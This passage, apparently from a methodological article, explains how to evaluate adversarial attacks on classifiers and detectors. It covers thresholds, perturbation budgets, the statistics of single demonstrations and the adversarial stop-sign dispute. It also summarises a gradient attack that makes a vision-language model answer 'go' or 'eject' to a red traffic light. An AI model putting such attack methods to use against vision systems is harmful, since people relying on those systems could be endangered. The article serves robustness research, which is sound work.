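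Another approach is to replace the confidence score. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a confidence threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly classified inputs raises the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under attack only from 53.58% to 57.23%. Applying the same rule to the true-class probability would raise accuracy to 88.75%, but a system in use doesn't know the true class. Pang and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to estimate the true-class probability divided by the confidence, then multiply the confidence by that estimate.

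For the cat that the attack in the first section turned into a dog, the confidence was 0.67 and the true-class probability was 0.24. A perfect estimate would be 0.36, which lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.24. For a correct answer, the perfect estimate is 1, so the score doesn't change. If a system first discards answers with a confidence below 0.5, a score based on perfect estimates would separate right answers from wrong ones exactly, with a cut-off at 0.5. In practice, a similar guarantee holds only where the estimate is close enough to the perfect one, and an attacker can target the estimate too. Pang and colleagues tested such adaptive attacks and still report gains in robust accuracy.

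### Choosing a threshold for a comparison

A common threshold is fair for comparing two attacks on one model. It also suits an operator whose software will apply the same threshold to every model it runs. It is a poor way to compare models, because their confidence scores don't share a scale. If one detector's scores were always half another's, the two would rank every box in the same order. But at a common threshold of 0.4, the first would discard the boxes that the second scored between 0.4 and 0.8, while the second would keep them.

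Testing each model at its default confidence threshold shows how the models compare as people usually run them. At their defaults, RT-DETRv2 and GDINO-Tiny look about equally vulnerable, with failure rates of 61.9% and 63.6%. At 0.1, the only threshold that all six detectors share, RT-DETRv2 fails nearly eight times as often as GDINO-Tiny. But if models are compared at their defaults, a developer could make a detector appear harder to fool by lowering its default threshold.

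A threshold matched on clean performance is better for comparing the models themselves, or two defences. Stutz et al. and Pang et al. both use rules of this kind. In the example with halved scores, matching halves the threshold too, and the difference disappears. The evaluator still has to decide what to match. Keeping 99% of correct answers doesn't equalise the number of wrong ones, so the error on clean images should be reported with the robust error. For detectors, matching the number of false boxes per image would probably be more useful. The matched threshold is also an estimate. With a 1% rejection limit and 1,000 held-out images, only about ten images fall below the threshold, so the true rejection rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

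A full curve is the right choice when nobody has chosen a threshold, or when two models' curves cross, as those of GDINO-Tiny and YOLO-World do. Crossing curves don't establish which model is better overall, but they show where the order changes. If the horizontal axis shows the share of clean answers that the system accepts instead of the raw threshold, as on a risk–coverage curve, the curve also has the advantages of matching. Stutz and colleagues plot robust error against the threshold but don't report the area under the detection curve, because most of that area comes from thresholds that would reject far too many clean images. Their objection is sound for a system that can tolerate losing only 1% of its correct answers.

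An evaluator who draws the curve from a single set of attacked images should check that the attack's stopping rule didn't depend on one particular threshold. The attack by Pham and colleagues ends once the detector reports no boxes. In one of their examples, a detector with a threshold of 0.50 reports none after 90 steps, while the same detector at 0.25 still reports objects, though inaccurately. More steps might have removed those detections too, so the evaluator needs to run the attack separately for each threshold.

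### The budget as a second cut-off

Like the confidence threshold, the perturbation budget ε is a cut-off, because an attack can succeed on an input only if the smallest perturbation that pushes the input's score past the threshold is no larger than ε.

In the MNIST results from Stutz and colleagues, which network does better depends on the perturbation budget, ε. At ε = 0.3, adversarial training has an error of 1.7% and CCAT 7.4%. At ε = 0.4, the errors are 100% and 11.9%. An evaluator who tested only at 0.3 would prefer adversarial training, even though it fails on every image when the perturbation is a third larger. On CIFAR-10, CCAT is slightly worse at the smaller budget and slightly better at the larger one, where the difference hardly matters because both networks get more than 90% of images wrong.

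The success rate depends on both the confidence threshold τ and the distortion limit ε. Pham and colleagues fixed the success rate at 97% and measured how much they had to distort the image for five sizes of the detector YOLOv8. Lower thresholds required more distortion. A curve over ε therefore applies only to the threshold the evaluator used. Drawing one curve for each of two or three plausible thresholds is a manageable compromise.

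For a patch, the budget is its area. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it fools the detector and the patches cover less than a stated area. For the attacks they compare with their own, they start with small patches and enlarge them until the detector fails. This gives the smallest successful area for each image, which is enough to plot success against area. They also report the average share of the object that the patches cover once an attack succeeds on at least 95% of images.

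*FADER* recommends plotting accuracy against attack strength for defences that use rejection, and treats a slow decline as the sign of a robust defence. The curve should start at ε = 0, where any errors occur without an attack, and continue well past the budget used in training. The attack has to run again at each budget, because scaling down a large perturbation rarely gives the most effective small one. If the error jumps just beyond the training budget, as it does for adversarial training on MNIST, the network has learned to resist perturbations of one particular size.

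## What a single demonstration can and cannot show

Goodfellow and colleagues made the best-known adversarial example from a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step of the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The confidence rose by almost 42 points, while the true-class probability fell to at most 0.7%, the total remaining for all classes other than "gibbon".

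A single adversarial example is enough to refute a claim that none exists. The altered panda image shows that GoogLeNet can change its label after a change too small to see, and that it can be wrong even when its confidence is above 99%.

A single demonstration shows only that an attack works on the kind of input it uses. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that the perturbation changes the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit picture. An attacker who can only submit an ordinary image file would therefore need a different example.

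The panda is a single image, so it can't show how often the attack succeeds. The paper's success rates come from other networks and much smaller images. With ε = 0.25, a shallow classifier mislabelled 99.9% of MNIST digits, and with ε = 0.1, a deeper network mislabelled 87.15% of CIFAR-10 photographs. These figures don't show how often a step of 0.007 changes GoogLeNet's label.

A single example also leaves the typical fall in true-class probability uncertain, because it doesn't show how much the fall varies between images. The panda may have been an easy target, since the network gave 42.3% to other classes before the attack. Testing one network also doesn't show whether the perturbation transfers to others. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reproduces the panda and describes the attack as having "moderate but limited ability" to fool the model after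 geometric changes. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture with both percentages but doesn't add a new trial.

### One trial

The exact binomial interval from the section on test inputs also works for tiny samples:

| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
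| 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |

A single attack, whether it succeeds or fails, is little evidence of how robust a classifier is. If it fails, the attack itself may have been weak. The confidence interval from one trial is wide, and even that interval assumes that someone drew the trial at random from the inputs of interest, which is rarely how people choose a demonstration.

### Attempts that nobody reports

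Suppose an attack works on 2% of photographs. The probability that someone who tries it on 100 photographs gets at least one success is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} = 0.87$$

and 35 photographs are enough for an even chance. If they publish only the success, a reader who takes it for the only trial will use the first row of the table and put the rate above 2.5%, which is already wrong. The full record, one success in 100, would put it below 5.4%.

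Choosing the largest fall in confidence to report also exaggerates the typical effect. If the falls are normally distributed with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the largest of 100 will typically be around 0.30, six times the mean.

Picking the best attempt is legitimate when a real attacker could do the same. Someone who wants to fool one camera can print 100 patches, test them at home and carry the best one outside. Suppose only 2% of the tests succeed. If two of the patches nearly always work and the rest never do, the attacker has found a good one. If every patch works 2% of the time, the chosen patch succeeded by luck and will fail about 98% of the time when used again. Retesting the chosen patch distinguishes these cases, so researchers should report results from tests run after the patch was chosen.

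### Three hundred frames of one video

Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contain 300 frames, and a paper that counts each frame as a trial appears to have a large sample. But neighbouring frames show the same object in the same light, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same video. The number of independent trials that would carry as much information as n frames is

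$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. For 300 frames with ρ = 0.9, it is 270.1, which leaves about 1.1 independent trials. A longer recording hardly helps, because the number of independent trials never exceeds 1/ρ. Ten 30-frame videos shot in different places would also total 300 frames but be worth about 11 trials.

The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of frames, but in a real video the correlation weakens as the camera moves. The formula also applies only to the success rate across scenes. The 300 frames are still useful evidence for narrower questions, such as whether the effect flickers or holds steady in this one scene.

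### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017 and 2018, several groups argued over whether a printed pattern could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign. The argument began with failed attacks. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, started from 100 photographs of stop signs taken from a car. They cropped each photograph to the sign, perturbed it with three methods, and printed the original and altered versions on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from two distances and ran the YOLO detector on the results. The distances were short because the prints were much smaller than real signs. These are the shares of prints that YOLO detected as stop signs:

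| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| The same method in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' search for a small change | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 m, but none had a visible effect at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the adversarial pattern. But YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m. The prints it still found may have been the clearest ones, which are probably the hardest to attack, so the low baseline detection rate could explain part of the difference between the two distances.

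Greater distance didn't always weaken the attack either. Lu and colleagues made another set of prints from 30 photographs, with perturbations computed against a traffic-sign classifier, and tested these on YOLO too. Under the fast gradient sign method, detection fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. The effect was stronger at the greater distance, though the fall there was only from about nine prints to two. They suggest that these perturbations were coarser and so easier to see from further away.

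They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign, one at a time, and drove towards it while running YOLO on two frames a second. The detector misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames but otherwise treated altered and unaltered prints alike. They argued that an occasional error would do little harm because a car's controller could take a majority vote over many frames. They acknowledged that their attack may have been weak because it also targeted parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs.

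#### Signs that fooled classifiers

Eykholt, Evtimov and others took the opposite side the same month, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). They optimised one pattern for its average performance over many views of the sign, using photographs from different distances and angles as well as artificial changes of brightness and position. Averaging favours patterns that work from many viewpoints over those that work from only one.

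Each altered sign was photographed from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The attack counted as a success only if the classifier labelled the altered sign "speed limit 45" and labelled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. A poster over the whole sign succeeded from all 15 positions, as did a set of abstract stickers. Stickers designed to look like graffiti succeeded from 10 positions, and all five failures were at 10 feet or closer. In drive-by tests at up to 20 miles an hour, the poster succeeded in all sampled frames and the abstract stickers in 84.8%.

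A single photograph can mislead readers about how strong an attack is. With the abstract stickers, seen head-on from 15 feet, the classifier gave 0.79 to "speed limit 45" and 0.05 to "stop". From 5 feet at 45 degrees, it gave them nearly equal confidences of 0.37 and 0.31. Both photographs count as successes, but publishing only the first would make the attack look much stronger than publishing only the second.

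The team cropped each photograph by hand before classifying it. When they instead cropped the images semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers' success rate fell to 70%, though the classifier still labeled 90% of the images as something other than "stop".

#### The same signs in front of detectors

The cropping became the main point of dispute in October. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the images and videos from the classifier study. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published images. In the videos, they detected altered signs about as well as real ones.

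Lu and colleagues argued that a tight crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the image reaches the classifier. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are usually a little off, so the pattern would also have to work when the sign shifts position within the box. They also questioned whether the classifier tests were relevant, since no practical system receives neatly cropped pictures of signs.

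The paper gives no detection rates, on the grounds that the effects are too strong to need significance tests. That is reasonable for the images, where the detectors missed nothing, but less so for the videos, where "about as well" could hide a modest fall in detection or a larger fall in confidence. Counting the frames in which the real and altered signs were detected would have settled this.

However, they concluded only that nobody had yet shown a physical adversarial example that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) later summarised the result in similarly narrow terms, as a failure of those particular attacks on the detectors of the time.

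*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017) repeats that Faster R-CNN reliably detects the signs from the classifier study. That same month, Eykholt's group published a short note on stickers designed to fool detectors.

#### Signs built for detectors

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) criticised that note for offering only a video of an indoor test at short distance and not revealing the algorithm. Their own attack on Faster R-CNN, published that April, changes only the red part of the sign, so that people can still read the word. In each round of optimisation, it places the sign on a background at a random size, position and rotation. It then pushes the detector towards a chosen wrong label in every region that the detector proposes as a possible object.

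In one demonstration, researchers photographed printed stop signs with adversarial patterns indoors, from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their most conspicuous pattern made the detector report a person with a higher score than any other object in 87% of cases. They chose "person" and "sports ball" as targets because these are similar to a stop sign in size and shape, and they tuned the strength of the perturbation by hand for each target. The 87% therefore applies to a favourable target. A label such as "truck", which the detector didn't report for small objects, would probably have a lower success rate.

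Eykholt's group followed in July with the full version of its attack. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, take the highest "stop sign" score that YOLO v2 gives to any box in the image and lower it until it falls below the threshold. Their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the optimisation. They then filmed the signs for several seconds while approaching from 30 feet. These are the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

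| Setting | YOLO v2, poster | YOLO v2, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 210 of 247 (85%) | 189 of 220 (86%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 146 of 230 (63%) | 84 of 209 (40%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

The Faster R-CNN columns measure transfer, because the group optimised the patterns only for YOLO. The group describes the videos as the same for both detectors, although the frame totals differ. The detectors also had different confidence thresholds, 0.1 for YOLO and 0.8 for Faster R-CNN. A sign that scored 0.7 would count as found by YOLO but missed by Faster R-CNN, so some of the apparent transfer may come from Faster R-CNN's higher threshold.

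The tables have no row for an unaltered sign. If Faster R-CNN missed an ordinary sign in 15% of the outdoor frames, most of the 19% miss rate with stickers would not be due to the attack. The group's earlier classifier study did include this baseline.

If each figure comes from one video, the table contains far fewer independent trials than frames. In another test, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make YOLO report stop signs that weren't there, and the success rate ranged from 25% to 79% between videos. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the correlation between frames of the same video, ρ, is the variance of the rates between videos divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. If the rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 around a mean of 0.5, ρ is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16. By that rough guess, 300 frames would be worth only about six independent trials.

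Eykholt and colleagues expect a real system to act on the majority of its predictions rather than on a few frames. By this standard, the attack succeeds against YOLO in all four of its table entries, but against Faster R-CNN only indoors. Four successes out of four give a confidence interval of 40% to 100% for the success rate.

#### What the exchange settled

The later attacks showed that adversarial patterns on printed stop signs could make a standard detector miss the signs, or mistake them for people, from a range of distances and angles. Lu and colleagues were correct in October 2017 when they stated that no evidence for such patterns existed, but the statement was out of date within a year. Their own failed attacks had shown only that patterns optimised for one view tend to fail in others. They were right, though, that an attack that works on a classifier doesn't automatically work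 on a detector, and the groups that succeeded had to redesign their attacks.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the detector alone, not a car's whole control system, so their results don't show how often such a sign would cause an accident. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) also questions whether anyone would bother with stickers, since an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Detectors already miss some unaltered signs, and signs sometimes blow over, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. This is a good argument against treating the stickers as a special danger to traffic, but it doesn't affect how far a pattern can lower a detector's score.

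### One scene under changing conditions

Varying the conditions of a demonstration makes it more informative, even without new scenes. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person indoors, and attacked the scene with two kinds of printed patch. The local patch was meant to hide a single object from YOLOv5 and had to overlap that object. The global patch, made with Lee and Kolter's method, was meant to suppress all of YOLOv3's detections and could lie elsewhere in the scene.

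They measured the local patch by the detector's average confidence in the object:

| Width of the local patch | Person | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.704 | 0.915 |
| 4 cm | 0.68 | 0.874 |
| 7 cm | 0.166 | 0.86 |
| 11 cm | 0 | 0.088 |
| 16 cm | 0 | 0 |

A demonstration with a 7 cm patch would appear to succeed on the person and fail on the racket. Even for the person, 0.166 is an average with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a single reading could easily have been 0 or 0.3.

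A larger patch also covers more of the object, so Schack and colleagues tested a control patch of random noise and accepted a result only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the control than with the adversarial patch. They don't report the control's scores, and they can't have applied the rule to every row. With the 4 cm patch on the person, the control would have needed a score of 0.98, well above the 0.704 with no patch.

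Rotation affected the two patches differently. The global patch still worked when tilted up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but it lost its effect when turned more than about 20 degrees in its own plane, like the hand of a clock. The local patch tolerated such turns better on some objects. The bottle stayed undetected even at 60 degrees, while the detector's confidence in the person rose from 0.192 to about 0.5 at 30 degrees. In a digital test, the global patch no longer hid the racket once the two were around 400 pixels apart.

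Changing the brightness had opposite effects on two objects in the same room. As the light rose from 6 to 45 lux, confidence under the local patch fell from 0.541 to 0.036 for the person but rose from 0 to 0.75 for the racket. Someone who tested only the person would conclude that bright light helps the attack and miss that it weakened the attack on the racket.

One experiment compared coloured light from a real lamp with a digital imitation. A small network learned the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation settings that best reproduced the lamp's effect. With the global patch in view, YOLOv3's mean average precision was 0.4 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the imitation, so the imitation made the patch look much more effective than it was.

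This comparison rests on one pair of images, and the network that chose the settings was trained and tested on only 28 images in total. It proves that a digital imitation can be badly wrong, but the 64% discrepancy in the abstract is not a typical error. Schack and colleagues acknowledge that they used one controlled indoor setting, few objects, ordinary paper and particular versions of YOLO. Their tables describe how the effect varies within that scene, and another scene could have different size or angle limits.

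### A red light in 2026

In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applied an old classifier evasion method to PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model. Given a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model answers "stop". The attacker can't change the question but knows it in advance, and has full access to the model.

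The attack uses projected gradient descent to raise the logit of "go" and lower that of "stop". The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so it works like a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. The post lists the two logits at several points. The last column follows from them, on the assumption that no other token has any probability:

| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | Highest possible probability of "stop" |
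|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.125 | 11.812 | 79% |
| 8 | 9.062 | 13.250 | 1.5% |
| 12 | 6.969 | 13.562 | 0.14% |
| 20 | 5.562 | 13.688 | 0.03% |

The answer flips between steps 4 and 8. Because the list begins at step 4, it doesn't show how far the probability fell from its value for the unaltered picture. Two logits also don't give the exact probability of "stop" at any step, since the other tokens have some probability too. A study of falling confidence would need the full softmax before and after the attack.

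NVIDIA repeated the procedure with "eject" as the target, an answer that makes no sense for a traffic light. This shows that the output isn't limited to "stop" and "go", the two words the question suggests, and a developer who planned only for those might overlook other outputs.

The post also confines the attack to a square in the image, to imitate a sticker. NVIDIA says such patches would probably fail as real stickers because they would have to be placed exactly to the pixel. It recommends adding random movements, rotations and changes of brightness to the optimisation, as the stop-sign researchers did in 2018.

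The example works as a tutorial, and it proves that an adversarial image exists for this model, picture and question. It is little evidence of the failure rate, because failure rates in the patch tests by Liang and colleagues varied greatly with the source of the images and the wording of the instruction.

The model is open and the post includes code, so the example should be easy to rerun. But an exact repeat would only confirm that the image exists. A more useful replication would use other traffic lights, wordings and models, and report the failures too.

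### From a demonstration to a measurement

To measure how often the traffic-light attack works and how far it lowers the probability of "stop", an experimenter needs to decide before the first run on the perturbation budget, the number of steps and what counts as a success. The experimenter also needs to define the pictures the result should apply to, for instance red lights seen from a car in daylight. The test pictures should be a random sample of these, not ones picked for a demonstration because they looked promising.

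The report should count every attempt, including pilot runs and abandoned settings. Eykholt and colleagues usefully mentioned that their first patterns failed when the sign moved, but they gave no number. If tuning is part of the attack, researchers can tune on one set of pictures and test the final version on another.

Tests should also pair every picture with every wording of the question and, for a physical test, with every distance and lighting condition. Varying one thing at a time on a single object would miss reversals like the one between the person and the racket. Each combination also needs several random seeds, because an attack that starts from a random point may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

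Each picture also needs two controls, its unaltered version and a copy with random noise of the same size as the perturbation. For a road sign, researchers can film an ordinary sign and one with plain stickers on the same route, at the same speed and time of day as the attacked sign. Eykholt's outdoor test lacked this comparison.

The last requirement is an interval that allows for repeated use of the same picture. Suppose the researchers can afford 600 runs, the attack succeeds in 70% of them, and the correlation between runs on the same picture is 0.5. The formula for video frames applies to each picture's runs, and the total depends on how they divide the 600:

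| Pictures | Runs on each | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2 | too few to calculate |
| 10 | 60 | 20 | 50% to 90% |
| 40 | 15 | 75 | 60% to 80% |
| 150 | 4 | 240 | 64% to 76% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 66% to 74% |

Adding new pictures is more useful than adding runs on old ones. The last design gives the narrowest interval, but it can't show how the wording or the seed changes the result for a given picture. A sensible compromise would be 40 pictures with five wordings and three seeds each, or 600 runs. The results for each wording should appear separately, because five wordings are too few to represent all the ways of asking the question.

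The researchers can use the same runs to measure the fall in confidence if they record the probability of "stop" before and after each attack. To get an interval for the mean fall, they can draw 40 pictures at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and keep all 15 runs of each picture they draw. They calculate the mean fall, repeat the draw a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. Drawing single runs instead of whole pictures would make the interval too narrow, because it would treat 15 attacks on one traffic light as attacks on 15 different ones.
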